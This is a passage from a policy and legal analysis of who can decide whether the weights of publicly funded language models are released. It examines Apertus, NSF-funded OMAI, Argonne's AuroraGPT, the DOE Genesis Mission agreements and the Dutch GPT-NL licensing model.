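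Swiss copyright law allows copying for scientific research if the researcher has lawful access to the work, and this exception does not depend on robots.txt. The universities could say they went further than the law required. A publisher could reply that a model for Swisscom's business customers is a product, so the exception does not cover it. The developers clearly anticipated the issue, since two lawyers from the firm Vischer, who also wrote a legal assessment of training data under Swiss law, advised on the first version.

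Images in version 1.5 may be more open to legal challenge. Some datasets recorded only the site that stored an image, not the web page it came from, and the team noted that it was not technically possible to filter these by opt-out. The team also chose to keep images from sites whose wishes it did not know. In one large collection, removing only images from sites that had opted out discarded about 2% of the material, while keeping only images from sites on a known list would have discarded about 96%. A photographer whose site was not on the list might object, but would have to show that the copying was unlawful before asking a judge to stop a release.

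Export controls look less promising as a way to withhold the weights. They cover listed military and dual-use goods, including some software, and Apertus does not appear to be listed. They also generally exempt material that is already public, but applying that exemption to a first upload would be somewhat circular, because the weights only become public through that upload. The ethics committees could demand changes to a study with human participants, but uploading a model is not such a study. A president could still ask a committee for advice, and its opinion might influence the decision.

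EU law also applies, because people in the EU can download the models. The developers published a summary of the training data and a document on transparency and copyright under the EU's Code of Practice. Xu and colleagues say that the Code document is voluntary and that the developers do not assert compliance with any obligation in either document. The Code's safety chapter does not apply because the models fall below the AI Act's systemic-risk threshold for training compute. The first 70-billion-parameter model took about 6.7 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and the total remains below the threshold with the extra computation for version 1.5.

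A Swiss law known as EMBAG probably does not require the universities to publish Apertus's weights. Since 2024 it has required federal authorities to publish the source code of software they develop, unless security or other people's rights prevent it. But the law is aimed at the central administration, and the universities belong to the decentralised part of the federal state, so it probably does not bind them unless the government has extended it. Even if it did, weights are not source code in the usual sense, so a university could publish all its training software and still withhold the weights.

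### Academic freedom and the universities' names

The Swiss constitution protects freedom of research, and the ETH Act repeats the guarantee for the two universities. A minister could restrict that freedom only with a legal basis, in the public interest and no further than necessary. Researchers can argue that publishing weights is part of publishing results, because without them nobody else can fully check the work. Some evidence supports this argument, as researchers have used Apertus's weights, including copies saved during training, to study why the model hallucinates and how it handles less common languages.

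However, Apertus is more than the output of one professor's laboratory. ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS announced both versions in their own names. The canton of Ticino uses the model to translate sensitive government documents, and a news outlet in Basel uses it to prepare its daily newsletter. If it fails badly, people will blame the universities. A university president can therefore argue that the release is an institutional act, which the institution may decide against. The professors could still publish a paper about the model, even if they could not release the model to the public under the university's name.

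Thomas Schulthess, the director of CSCS, has said that Apertus is "not a conventional case of technology transfer from research to product". That slightly supports the professors' case, but he also called it a driver of innovation for society and industry, which sounds more like public infrastructure than a private research interest. Academic freedom also does not settle a disagreement among the researchers. If the safety lead opposed a release that the project leads wanted, there would be academics on both sides.

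The institutional argument is a convincing case for letting the presidents decide, but a much weaker one for letting a minister decide, because the law protects the universities' independence as well as their professors' research. Short of an emergency, a minister would have to persuade the presidents or the ETH Board, or change the rules in advance. The Federal Council could add a requirement for safety reviews to its objectives for the universities, but the current objectives run until the end of 2028. CSCS expects regular updates to Apertus over the coming years, so several more releases could come before then.

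## Federally funded models in the United States: a non-profit and the national laboratories

In the United States, the government's power over a model depends on how it funded the model. The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds research at universities and similar institutions, which own what they build. The Department of Energy pays contractors to run its national laboratories and owns most of the software they write. The Department of Energy could therefore stop a release much more easily than NSF could.

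### A $152 million award for open models

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) is a non-profit in Seattle that develops Olmo, a family of language models, and Molmo, which also handles images. In August 2025 it won $152 million for a five-year project called Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI). NSF is contributing $75 million and the chipmaker Nvidia $77 million, according to Ai2 (2025). Noah A. Smith, who is also a professor at the University of Washington, leads the project.

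Both the funder and the developer have promised openness. NSF announced a "fully open suite" of models for American scientists. Its award summary, *Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science*, describes open models that researchers can adapt with their own data. Peddie reported in *Allen Institute to lead $152 million NSF open AI model program* that Ai2 would publish the complete weights and training data. Ai2 has a record of doing this. In a year-end newsletter, Ai2 (2025) listed weights, data, training code and evaluation tools among the things it had published that year.

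Neither the full terms of the award nor Ai2's agreement with Nvidia seems to be public. Nvidia is paying slightly more than the government and could have negotiated a say in releases. But the general rules for federal grants are public, and they set out what NSF can do unless the award adds other terms.

### A right to publish, but not to forbid

The main provision is *Intangible property* (2 CFR 200.315) in the Code of Federal Regulations. Under it, the recipient of an award owns what it develops and may claim copyright. The government has a free and irrevocable right to reproduce, publish and use the work for federal purposes, and to let others do so. The funding agency can require the recipient to put the work in a public repository. The government may also obtain and publish data produced under the award.

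All these powers favour release. If Ai2 finished an OMAI model and decided to keep it private, NSF could probably demand the weights and publish them. Whether copyright covers weights would matter less than in Switzerland, because the government's right to data does not depend on copyright. But this provision would not allow NSF to forbid Ai2 from publishing the weights.

NSF's lawyers might look for such a power in the rule that a recipient must not "encumber" its property without the agency's approval. They could argue that an irrevocable open licence is an encumbrance because it permanently limits what the owner can do. The argument is weak, because "encumber" normally refers to mortgages and similar claims, and NSF is paying Ai2 to make open models. The paragraph containing this rule also requires recipients to use the property for the purpose the award authorised, which would count against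 Ai2 if it withheld the weights for good.

NSF has more leverage through its funding. Federal rules let an agency end an award that no longer serves the agency's priorities, if the award's terms allow it. NSF ended more than a thousand grants in 2025, though courts restored some of them. A threat to end OMAI might persuade Ai2 to withhold a model, but it would be less effective towards the end of the five years.

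### Secrecy through classification

An agency could try to write a right of approval into a grant, but a White House policy from 1985 discourages this. The policy, National Security Decision Directive 189 (*National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*), was a response to fears that the Soviet bloc was using American technology to strengthen its armed forces. A study led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, had found that universities and open scientific communication were a minor source of the technology leaks.

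The directive covers fundamental research, which is basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. These results should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security requires control, the government must use classification, its formal system for keeping information secret. An agency must consider whether classification is appropriate before it makes an award, and then review its awards periodically. It may not restrict unclassified research or its publication "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

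That exception could be large. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued at the time that the directive and its cover memorandum contained a loophole. Export-control law is an obvious candidate for an applicable statute. Another is the Atomic Energy Act, which treats certain nuclear information as secret from the moment it exists. The Defense Department later firmly supported openness. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Under Secretary Carter called classification "the only appropriate mechanism" in a memo and promised that the department would impose no other restrictions.

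Suppose a university biologist uses an NSF grant to train a language model on scientific papers, and an NSF official fears that it could help someone make a toxin. Under the directive, the official cannot simply tell the university to delay releasing the weights. An agency with classification authority would have to decide that the weights qualify, which would be difficult. The executive order on classification covers only information that belongs to the government, is under its control, or was produced by or for it. The university owns the weights, so the main question would be whether a model built with a grant is built "for" the government. The order also forbids classifying basic research that has no clear connection to national security.

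Export controls would not help the official much either, because they generally exempt fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of some very large models, but the rule exempted published weights. Four months later the department announced that it would not enforce it.

Directive 189's protection of OMAI is less certain. The policy applies to "colleges, universities and laboratories", and Ai2 is not a university. It could call itself a laboratory, but the directive's background section mentions only federal laboratories. NSF could also argue that OMAI is infrastructure and not research. Both arguments against coverage seem strained, given the directive's purpose. However, the directive is only presidential policy, so a president could change it without Congress, and a developer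 probably could not enforce it in court.

### AuroraGPT and its owner

Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, is one of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories. Its AuroraGPT project, named after the laboratory's largest supercomputer, Aurora, aims to build a series of increasingly powerful models for science. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *AuroraGPT* describes the project as a pilot under Rick Stevens and Ian Foster.

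Thakur (2025) writes in *AuroraGPT* that the project is internal and that Argonne pays for it with laboratory-directed research money, the part of a laboratory's budget that it can spend on projects of its own choosing. Argonne therefore funds the project as well as developing it and operating the supercomputer, and there may be no outside grant agreement that obliges it to publish anything.

However, the government probably owns the weights, not Argonne. Under Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract*, which covers another Energy Department laboratory, the government owns the technical data and software that the laboratory first produces, unless the department's Patent Counsel directs otherwise. The department uses standard terms for its laboratories, so Argonne's contract is likely to be similar, and weights probably count as either data or software. The department could then forbid a release as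 owner, without having to show that release would be dangerous.

Researchers can use AuroraGPT through Argonne's inference service, which runs models on the laboratory's machines and answers requests. The service also offers open models from Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to 01net's *Argonne Launches First Large-Scale AI Inference Service for Open Science*. Nextgov's *Argonne launches high-performance computing-backed AI research service* (2026) listed eight other national laboratories whose researchers have access.

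This arrangement lets scientists use AuroraGPT without having its weights, but it does not show that anyone decided to withhold them. Argonne may see little point in publishing an experimental model when people can already download the others.

### How a laboratory clears a release

Argonne would have to put the weights through a review before publishing them. The Department of Energy's *Prepare for Data Preservation and Sharing* asks research teams to have "all digital objects" reviewed before they share them outside the project. It does not mention weights, but they are clearly digital objects. The guidance lists the main checks and lets each institution decide who carries them out. At a national laboratory, the following people usually do so, though job titles vary.

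| Check | Who usually signs | Grounds for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | A derivative classifier, who is an employee trained to apply the department's secrecy guides, or the laboratory's classification officer in harder cases | The material contains classified information |
| Export control | The laboratory's export control office | The release would give foreigners controlled technology without a licence |
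| Intellectual property | The technology transfer office, and the department's Patent Counsel if the laboratory wants to claim copyright | The laboratory still has to file a patent application, a partner's data is confidential, or somebody else holds the rights |
| Departmental approval | The Energy Department programme that paid for the work | The programme objects to an open licence or has other plans for the software |

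Classification is the most powerful of these checks, because disclosing classified information can be a crime and the laboratory's director cannot waive the rules. It is also the hardest to apply to weights, because a reviewer can't read billions of numbers and compare them with a classification guide, as they would a paper. The reviewer would have to examine the training data or the model's responses to questions. If all the data was public, the decision will usually be easy, although a capable model might still combine public facts into something that is classified under a guide.

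The export control office has the same circular problem as in Switzerland, because the exemption for public software applies only after the upload.

The intellectual property check is more routine. The technology transfer office would check whether the team built on somebody else's model, such as Llama, and whether the licences for the training data allow publication. Patent Counsel is involved because the government owns the software by default. The company or university that runs the laboratory normally needs permission to claim copyright before it can license the software in its own name.

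Departmental approval is the least predictable step for AuroraGPT. Since Argonne's own research fund paid for the work, no programme in Washington has an obvious right to object. The decision might fall to the laboratory's managers or to the department's local office. Laboratories report their published results to the department's Office of Scientific and Technical Information for its public record, but this is not an approval step.

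### What the Genesis Mission adds

The Department of Energy leads the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the executive order that created it, calls for new scientific foundation models but has no rule on publishing their weights. It requires the energy secretary to write standard agreements for sharing models and clear policies on ownership and licensing. Outside partners who use the mission's models must comply with classification, privacy and export-control requirements. The secretary must also structure partnerships to protect federal research assets and "maximize public benefit", which could support either publishing a model or withholding it.

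The Genesis Mission had 297 projects by the end of its first year of awards, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Participating companies must negotiate an "Other Transaction" agreement, a flexible contract outside the usual grant rules. These agreements let the department claim significant rights over new intellectual property, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Department of Energy Selects 278 Genesis Mission Projects* (2026).

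Unlike the laboratory guidance, the Department of Energy's public template, *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026), mentions weights. It defines an "AI Artifact" to include a model's architecture, parameters and weights. Before signing, the recipient must submit a plan that identifies which models it will release under an open-source licence and gives "a specific justification" for any exceptions. The department reviews and approves later changes to the plan.

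The recipient therefore has to give a reason for withholding a model, but not for publishing it. Acceptable reasons for limiting the release of scientific data include security, privacy, business confidentiality and American competitiveness, and the same reasons would presumably apply to a model. In the plan, the recipient should also consider limited access as an alternative to complete secrecy.

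The agreement comes with either open or proprietary terms on data. Under the open terms, the department encourages recipients to publish their results, and it gets unlimited rights in any data they deliver, including the right to distribute it to the public. If a company delivered its weights but refused to publish them, the department could probably publish them itself. The clause that requires the department's approval for press releases about the work does not require approval for publication, so a company could release its weights before it had permission to announce them in a press release.

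### Thirty days, or ninety for nuclear information

The template's clearest ground for stopping a release is classification. The department does not expect these projects to produce classified information, but it may review their results at any time. A recipient that thinks its own results need to be classified must notify two officials and send the material by registered mail to the director of the department's Office of Classification and Information Control. (A model with 400 billion parameters takes up about 800 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so the envelope would have to hold a hard drive.)

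The recipient must restrict access while it waits, but for no more than 30 days after the office receives the material. The limit is 90 days for information about nuclear energy or about the production or use of materials such as plutonium and enriched uranium.

Suppose a company discovers that its new model can generate instructions for enriching uranium, and the office receives the drive on Monday 8 March 2027. If the office has not replied by 6 June, the agreement no longer requires the company to restrict access. Under the EU's grant agreement, by contrast, an amendment counts as refused if the Commission does not reply. The company would still be unwise to publish on 7 June, because the Atomic Energy Act would apply regardless of the agreement.

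The clause comes fairly close to a formal withholding procedure. It names the office that decides and the events that start a review, and it takes its criteria from the rules on classification. (It cites a 1995 executive order that another order replaced in 2009.) But it does not require the office to record its reasons, and it does not cover dangers that involve no classifiable information, such as a model's ability to write fraudulent emails.

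### Genesis-Science-1

On 7 August 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced a programme of open-weight models for science. The first is Genesis-Science-1, which the American company Arcee AI is developing with the national laboratories. The planned release includes the weights and a technical report, according to the Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1*.

The department's published checks apply to what goes into the model. Organisations that want to contribute data, tests or software must pass five "gates": scientific fit, rights and handling, readiness for evaluation, technical integration and final selection (Department of Energy programme website, 2026). Material from the laboratories must also pass the department's release review before Arcee can use it, according to Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026). It is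 sensible to check for secrets at this stage, because leaving a document out of the training data is much easier than removing its contents from a finished model.

None of the gates covers the decision to publish the weights. Arcee AI plans to "conduct evaluation and release" itself and has secured the computing power, so it will probably have the weights and could publish them unless its contract with the department requires approval. That contract does not seem to be public.

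The department and Arcee promise that people will approve decisions involving "safety, security, publication, and resource use". The surrounding text is about what Genesis-Science-1 may do while it carries out research tasks, so "publication" more likely means publishing the model's scientific results than releasing its weights. The Genesis Mission's models team, which has experts from all 17 laboratories, might be a better source of evidence for a release decision. According to the Department of Energy's *Models Team Fact Sheet*, the team creates tools to test models for safety as well as scientific validity, though running such tests does not in itself give it a veto.

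### Would the laboratory review stop a dangerous model?

The laboratory review appears to have everything a formal withholding procedure needs. A plan to publish triggers it, particular officials decide, laws and departmental guides supply the criteria, and the signed forms provide a record. On paper, this is a more complete procedure than the public documents show for ALIA or Apertus. The details would need to be checked against each laboratory's internal rules.

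But the review applies to information in general, and its main purpose is to establish whether the laboratory may lawfully release it. Suppose testers at Argonne found that a model gave good advice on breaking into hospital computers. If its training data was public and its licences were in order, the model might well pass every check in the table. Argonne's director could still refuse to publish it, and the department, as the owner, could forbid publication. Either would be making a management decision without written criteria for what counts as too dangerous.

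There is no publicly known case of the review stopping a language model. This is weak evidence that it never has, because laboratories have little reason to announce a refusal, and the reasons for a refusal on classification grounds might be secret. The review could also affect a model without a refusal, if researchers left sensitive data out of training or never asked to publish the weights.

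## GPT-NL: a publicly funded model whose weights are available only under licence

GPT-NL is a Dutch and English language model that the Dutch government paid for and the public cannot download. TNO, the national institute for applied research, is leading its development. Its partners are SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and research institutes, and the Netherlands Forensic Institute (NFI), a justice ministry laboratory. GPT-NL's weights stay private unless the project agrees to license them to a particular user, whereas the weights of OpenEuroLLM or Apertus would be published unless somebody intervened.

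TNO mentions security as one reason for making the weights available only under licence, but its other reasons have more to do with money and the people who supplied the training data.

### From an "open" model to a licensed one

In spring 2023 the Dutch economics ministry asked public research institutes which new facilities they needed. RVO, the ministry's subsidy agency, received 71 proposals worth about €1 billion, twice the budget for the years up to 2031, according to the ministry's *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2024). An advisory committee picked 14 for immediate funding. RVO's *Rangschikking faciliteiten voor toegepast onderzoek* (2023) ranks GPT-NL twelfth, with a score of 3.7 out of 5 and a budget of €13,511,201.

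In its comments on the winning proposals, *Tekst bij gehonoreerde voorstellen FTO*, the committee already complained that TNO had said little about the terms on which anyone besides the three partners could use the facility. It considered open innovation an important condition for this project and advised the ministry to check what cooperation TNO had in mind. The minister adopted the committee's funding advice in full on 17 October 2023, according to the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Kamerbrief over toekenningen faciliteiten voor toegepast onderzoek* (2024). It is not public whether anyone carried out the check.

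Two weeks later the partners announced the project in TNO's *The Netherlands starts realisation GPT-NL, its own open AI-language model* (2023). Despite the title, the announcement included no promise to publish the weights. It described a "virtual facility" open to partners who wanted to contribute data or develop applications. Computable, a Dutch IT magazine, explained at the time that anyone would be able to see how the software worked. So TNO may not have broken a promise, although many people would take "open language model" to mean one they could download. TNO (2026) later described openness as a spectrum, with models whose data, code and weights are all available at the fully open end. By that standard GPT-NL is only partly open.

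Training began in June 2025. In July the members of NDP Nieuwsmedia, the association of commercial news publishers, agreed to supply articles from more than 30 newspapers and other titles. They and the news agency ANP provided over 20 billion tokens, which TNO expected would double its stock of high-quality Dutch text (TNO, *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL*, 2025).

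The first pilots started in February 2026. By then the weights were available on request but not as open source, according to Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* (2026). TNO planned a wider release for the second half of the year. In late June, CENL's *KB Becomes Launching Partner of GPT-NL* (2026) gave the end of the year as the date for the public version. In November the publisher DPG Media was testing the model in its newsroom. As of early December there seems to be no announcement that the wider release has begun. "Public" will presumably mean that more people can apply for a licence.

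Other parts of the project are open. TNO publishes the source code, and the *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) makes much of the training text available under permissive licences. The corpus contains 36 billion Dutch tokens and about 487 billion tokens of English, German, Danish and computer code. TNO planned to publish only descriptions of the protected material, such as the newspaper archives.

### Does the subsidy require a fee?

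Computer Weekly reported that the price of the weights has to cover the project's running costs "as required by the subsidy conditions". If that is right, GPT-NL differs from projects with EU or American grants, whose terms mostly favour publication. The Dutch funder might be able to object if TNO gave the weights away.

The decision that awarded TNO the money does not seem to be public. The official gazette, Staatscourant (2025), printed rules for a later round from the same fund, but they cover extra money for four other institutes. The best available evidence is the form that applicants had to fill in for the 2023 round, RVO's *Format Projectplan* (2023). It asked them for:

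- a business plan under which the institute itself would bear the running costs after four years
- a fee for using the facility, with a calculation of the cost
- an explanation of why the fee for "economic activities" was a market price
- access for several users on transparent and non-discriminatory terms

The form therefore provides for commercial users to pay. It allows a charge for other users but does not set one, and it does not prohibit giving research results away. On a strict reading, however, TNO could not offer a free download to everybody, because that would include companies. It could perhaps publish the weights under a non-commercial licence and sell a separate licence to companies.

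These requirements closely resemble the EU's state aid rules, which stop governments from using subsidies to distort competition. Under Article 26 of the General Block Exemption Regulation, a research facility built with public money must charge a market price and be open to several users. Otherwise, a subsidised laboratory could rent out its equipment at prices no private competitor could afford to match.

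The market-price rule suits a wind tunnel, which only one company can use at a time, better than model weights, which any number of people can copy and use. The Commission's framework for research aid also treats the wide, non-exclusive dissemination of results, for example as open software, as a non-economic activity. TNO could have argued that publishing the weights was dissemination and that the market-price rule applied only to services such as hosting and support. It is hard to tell without the award decision whether RVO would have accepted this, but EU law does not seem to rule it out.

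It is also unclear what a market price would be, since Apertus is free and, as the test results below suggest, probably better. TNO can reply that its customers are paying for lawful data and Dutch support, which they cannot get with a free download. That is a good reason to charge for a service, but TNO could do so without keeping the weights secret. The running costs are for staff, updates and computers, and software companies have long covered such costs by selling support for free programs.

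### What the publishers wanted

Cost recovery explains a price. The publishers' worries do more to explain why TNO wants to know who has a copy.

As with Apertus, the worry is that the model will reproduce passages it has memorised. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can block such answers and limit the number of questions, but somebody with the weights can ask millions of questions and examine the probability of every possible next word. The publishers therefore insisted on strict terms to prevent people from extracting articles.

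TNO's progress report *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL* (2026) says that TNO built in extra measures for this purpose but does not specify them. If TNO changed the training so that the model memorised less, as the Apertus team did, the protection is in the weights themselves, and a free download would be about as safe for the publishers as a licensed copy. If the measures are filters around the model, anyone who downloaded it could switch them off, and TNO would have a strong reason to choose its users carefully.

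Copyright law may be another reason for caution. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case about song lyrics. According to UKB (2025), the consortium of Dutch university libraries, the court found that the model had memorised the lyrics, and that this was itself an infringement not covered by the exception for text and data mining. OpenAI could still appeal when UKB was writing. If other courts agree, publishing weights that contain a memorised article could count as distributing copies of it. The Dutch publishers gave TNO permission to train on their archives, but that does not necessarily include permission to distribute copies to the public.

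The publishers also have a financial interest in the licence. TNO could not afford to pay for the archives in advance, so it offered the suppliers half the net revenue from commercial licences, which they would lose if the weights were free. The other half goes towards continuing GPT-NL, and a supplier may take access to the model instead of money, according to slides in Marketing OGZ's *GPT-NL* (2025).

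So a free release could breach the bargain with the publishers even if nobody ever extracted an article. This may be the hardest objection to overcome, because better technology would not remove it. TNO would have to pay the suppliers from another source, probably more government funding.

### Keeping track of the users

TNO itself stresses a more practical reason. Its *GPT-NL* explains that a controlled licence lets the institute know who uses the model and tell those users about changes, for example after a supplier has opted out.

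This is useful, but TNO could do it in less restrictive ways. It could register users without screening them, as the Apertus developers do for version 1.5. It could also forbid users to redistribute the weights, whereas the Apache licence for Apertus allows redistribution.

Emailing users about an opt-out does not remove the data either. GPT-NL is designed to run on a customer's own servers, so a customer who ignores the email can keep using the old version. The email has an effect only if the licence requires customers to install the new version and TNO is willing to enforce that requirement. The progress report describes making sure every customer has the latest version as a difficulty.

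TNO also says that the licence avoids compromising "security or regulatory compliance", but does not name a regulation. It is probably not the AI Act, which reduces the paperwork for openly licensed models below the systemic-risk threshold. GPT-NL is far below that threshold. According to the project's slides, training uses more than a trillion tokens. With one trillion, a model would need about 1.7 trillion active parameters to reach the threshold, and training it would cost far more than the project's €13.5 million budget.

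Data protection is a better reason for requiring a licence. Under Article 19 of the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, an organisation that erases somebody's personal data must inform everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If the weights turned out to contain a person's medical history, TNO could warn its licensees, but it could not warn anonymous downloaders. Such cases should be rare, however, because TNO removed or anonymised personal data before training. The law also does not clearly forbid a developer from releasing weights in a way that makes warnings impossible.

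A model with modest abilities adds little security risk, because criminals can already get stronger ones for free. TNO may mean a different risk, such as attempts to recover the training data.

### Who can say yes or no

TNO is the lead applicant for the subsidy and deals with prospective customers, so it is the most likely licensor. The agreement among the three partners does not seem to be public, and it is unclear whether SURF and the NFI must approve each licence or could block a free release. SURF runs Snellius, the national supercomputer on which the partners trained the model, and might therefore have a copy of the weights. The NFI certainly has one, because it is adapting the model to analyse criminal evidence. (Nobody would expect the NFI to publish that version.)

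RVO pays TNO on behalf of the economics ministry. Under Dutch administrative law, a public body can attach conditions to a subsidy and can reduce or reclaim the money if the recipient breaks them. That gives RVO leverage over a release that ignored the conditions, but there is no sign that it approves individual licences. If TNO wanted to publish the weights, it would be wise to ask RVO first. RVO's consent would settle the question of cost recovery, but TNO would still be bound by its promises to the publishers.

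The interior ministry, by contrast, has influence as a large customer. It leads the government's work on testing the model, according to Digital Government's *GPT-NL preparing for next phase* (2026), and it financed three of the first five pilots. It can ask for changes or choose another supplier, but being a customer gives it no right to decide who else gets the weights.

The most unusual body is the Content Board, which represents the data suppliers. Membership is voluntary. TNO set up the board because it did not want suppliers to sell their data once and have no further involvement. TNO describes it as a kind of consortium whose shared goal is a successful language model. The National Library has been a member since 2024.

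It is unclear how much power the board has. TNO says its members have "a voice" in the future of GPT-NL. CENL, the association of European national librarians, says the National Library "has a say" in the model's development, and Computable says members think along with the developers. These phrases suggest an advisory role. None of the descriptions mentions a vote, a quorum or a veto, though the board has governance rules that might provide for one.

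A veto is more likely to come from an individual supplier's contract than from the Content Board. Each supplier signs a "content contributor agreement", which leaves it the owner of its data and sets the terms on which GPT-NL may use it. If such an agreement allows TNO to provide the model only under a licence that protects the content, TNO cannot publish the weights without that supplier's consent. TNO uses uniform rules for all its suppliers, so dozens of organisations could have the same right. A single newspaper group could then block publication even if a majority of the board advised in favour of it.

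### When a supplier leaves

TNO originally wanted suppliers to be able to join and leave at any time, but gave up the idea because it could not retrain the model after each departure. According to the progress report, if a supplier wants to leave, TNO can either take measures to keep the supplier's content out of the model's answers or continue to pay the supplier until a new version of the model replaces the current one.

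If a magazine publisher left in March 2027, TNO might, under the first option, send its customers a filter that blocks passages from the magazine. TNO could apply the filter in a version it hosts, but customers with the weights would have to install it themselves. Under the second option, nothing would change for the customers. The publisher would receive its share of the revenue until the next version appeared, and TNO would leave the magazine's articles out of that version.

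TNO does not promise to withdraw the weights in either case. A supplier therefore has the most leverage before training, when it can refuse to provide its data or insist on terms for the release. After that, it has a right to money or to a filter, and perhaps a claim for breach of contract.

UKB's copyright group advised the university libraries in December 2025 that they could not give GPT-NL permission to use most of the theses, dissertations and articles in their collections, because the rights belong to students, researchers and publishers. It warned that if courts decide that training requires prior consent, rightholders who never gave it could ask a judge to order the model taken off the market. This supports TNO's cautious data policy, because a developer that asks permission first may have to restrict its weights but is less likely to face a court order to withdraw them.

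### What the licence is known to require

TNO plans one licence for professional users and a separate arrangement for researchers. Neither seems to have been published in full, so the table relies on what TNO and others have said about them.

| Question | What is known | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply? | Organisations and researchers | Whether private individuals and foreign companies may apply |
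| Who approves? | TNO handled requests to join the pilots | Who makes the final decision, and whether an applicant can appeal |
| On what grounds can TNO refuse? | For the pilots, an unsuitable use or lack of capacity | The criteria for an ordinary licence |
| What does it cost? | UKB says non-commercial researchers are to get it free; pilot customers pay for staff time, a licence and an optional community fee | The price for companies, which TNO had not set by spring 2026 |
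| Must users update? | TNO will tell them about new versions | Whether they must install them, and how soon |
| Must users ever delete the weights? | Nothing | Whether TNO can demand deletion after a breach or when the licence ends |

TNO markets GPT-NL for professional and enterprise use, so a hobbyist may have little chance of getting a licence. Early users were mostly close to the project. In June 2026 the four "launching partners" were the interior ministry, the National Library, and two of the organisations that built the model, TNO and the NFI.

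Controlled access normally requires a decision about each applicant, as it did when Sweden's GPT-SW3 was available only by application. Each application for GPT-NL therefore triggers a review by TNO and probably leaves a record, either a signed licence or a letter of refusal. But TNO has no public criteria or named decision-maker, so its process falls short of a formal withholding procedure, at least on paper. A rejected applicant might not know which rule it had failed to meet.

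Refusing a company on unpublished criteria could conflict with the subsidy, because RVO's form calls for transparent and non-discriminatory access. TNO could probably justify a refusal if the company wanted to extract newspaper articles, but would find it harder if the only reason was that the company was building a rival model.

### What the copyright policy costs

A model that few people can obtain is hard to judge. This became a public issue in June 2026, when users suddenly lost access to Anthropic's Fable model and Dutch commentators debated whether GPT-NL could replace American AI. Edwin Rijgersberg, who had led the project at the NFI until September 2025, published an analysis of test results that TNO had quietly released in late 2025. *GPT-NL respects copyright* (2026), an article by Paul Keller for the European digital policy think tank Open Future, describes and extends that analysis.

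Rijgersberg compared GPT-NL with GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B, which the project had chosen as reference points, and with the newer Mistral Small 3.2. On each of four Dutch tests, at least two of these models outscored GPT-NL, although none of the three had been built specifically for Dutch. GPT-NL scored barely above guessing on factual knowledge.

Rijgersberg put much of the blame on the data policy. TNO uses only text it has positive permission to use, so it avoids the open web in principle and also leaves out Wikipedia. EU law would have allowed it to train on lawfully accessible web pages whose owners had not opted out. By his count, GPT-NL had fewer than 55 billion Dutch tokens, about a tenth of its training data. A single public collection of web text, HPLT v3.0, has more than 150 billion.

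Keller added a comparison with the smaller version of Apertus, whose developers removed sites that had opted out but otherwise used the web. It beat GPT-NL on all four tests, although it has fewer parameters and was not designed for Dutch:

- Factual knowledge. Apertus scored 41.46 on a scale where guessing gets about 0 and a perfect performance gets 100. That is roughly level with GPT-3.5.
- Summaries. GPT-NL scored about 61, which sounds respectable, but on this measure even a small model that summarises Dutch badly gets about 61. Apertus scored higher.
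- Reading comprehension and grammar. Apertus was comfortably ahead on both.

These results are fairly damaging, but they do not prove that the copyright policy is the cause. Apertus had more training data of a different kind, and the models differ in other ways too, as Keller acknowledges. GPT-NL was also tested before the final stage of training, in which a model learns to follow instructions. Rijgersberg expected that stage to help a little without changing the overall result.

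TNO does not seem to have answered the analysis in detail. In TNO's progress report, published four months earlier, product manager Saskia Lensink said that GPT-NL had to be useful in practice but did not need to equal the world's best models at once. She said it was already better than older models such as "ChatGPT-3" at some tasks, including summarising. That is hard to reconcile with a score at the bottom of the scale, unless TNO was using a different test or a later version. The project's slides had given the target as the level of Llama 2 7B or the original GPT-3, both several years behind the leading models by then.

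Outsiders could quickly check much of GPT-NL's performance if they had the weights. Instead, they have to rely on TNO's figures and on customers, who as of June had not described the model's performance on the record.

### Should the public be able to download it?

One argument for publishing GPT-NL's weights is that the public paid for the model. Taxpayers spent €13.5 million on it, and the interior ministry then paid again to test it. Schools, start-ups and programmers helped to fund the model but get nothing directly in return. Publishing the weights would also let researchers look for errors and biases before the government relies on the model to draft letters about debts and benefits.

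Keller's argument about revenue supports the same conclusion. He argues that half the income from a model few companies want is not worth much to a newspaper. He would prefer a levy on all commercial AI models trained on public information, with the proceeds shared among publishers, libraries and others. Publishers' income would then not depend on keeping one model's weights private. But no such levy exists, and rightholders have so far opposed one.

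TNO's defenders can answer that public money paid for only part of the model. The publishers contributed decades of journalism without an advance payment, on the understanding that TNO would protect it and share the revenue. If TNO broke that promise, it would deserve to lose those publishers, and a later project would have trouble finding others. The licence also gives customers most of what they want from a national model. They can run GPT-NL on their own servers, where no foreign company can cut it off, and they know where the data came from.

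The defence is persuasive for the existing weights, because TNO should keep its promise to the publishers, but less so as a general policy for public models. TNO chose to offer a share of licence revenue when it could have asked the ministry for money to buy the rights outright, or left the newspapers out. The promise is also no reason for the licence terms or the grounds for refusal to be hard to find. Researchers are supposed to get the model free, so the publishers would lose no income if TNO accepted any researcher who agreed in writing not to extract articles or share the files.

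TNO, or anyone else with enough computing time, could also train a second model on the public corpus alone and publish its weights. Without the news archives, which made up roughly a third of the Dutch text, this model would probably be weaker than GPT-NL, which is unattractive given the test scores. But no newspaper contract would restrict it, and the only current objection left for TNO to settle with RVO would be the subsidy conditions.

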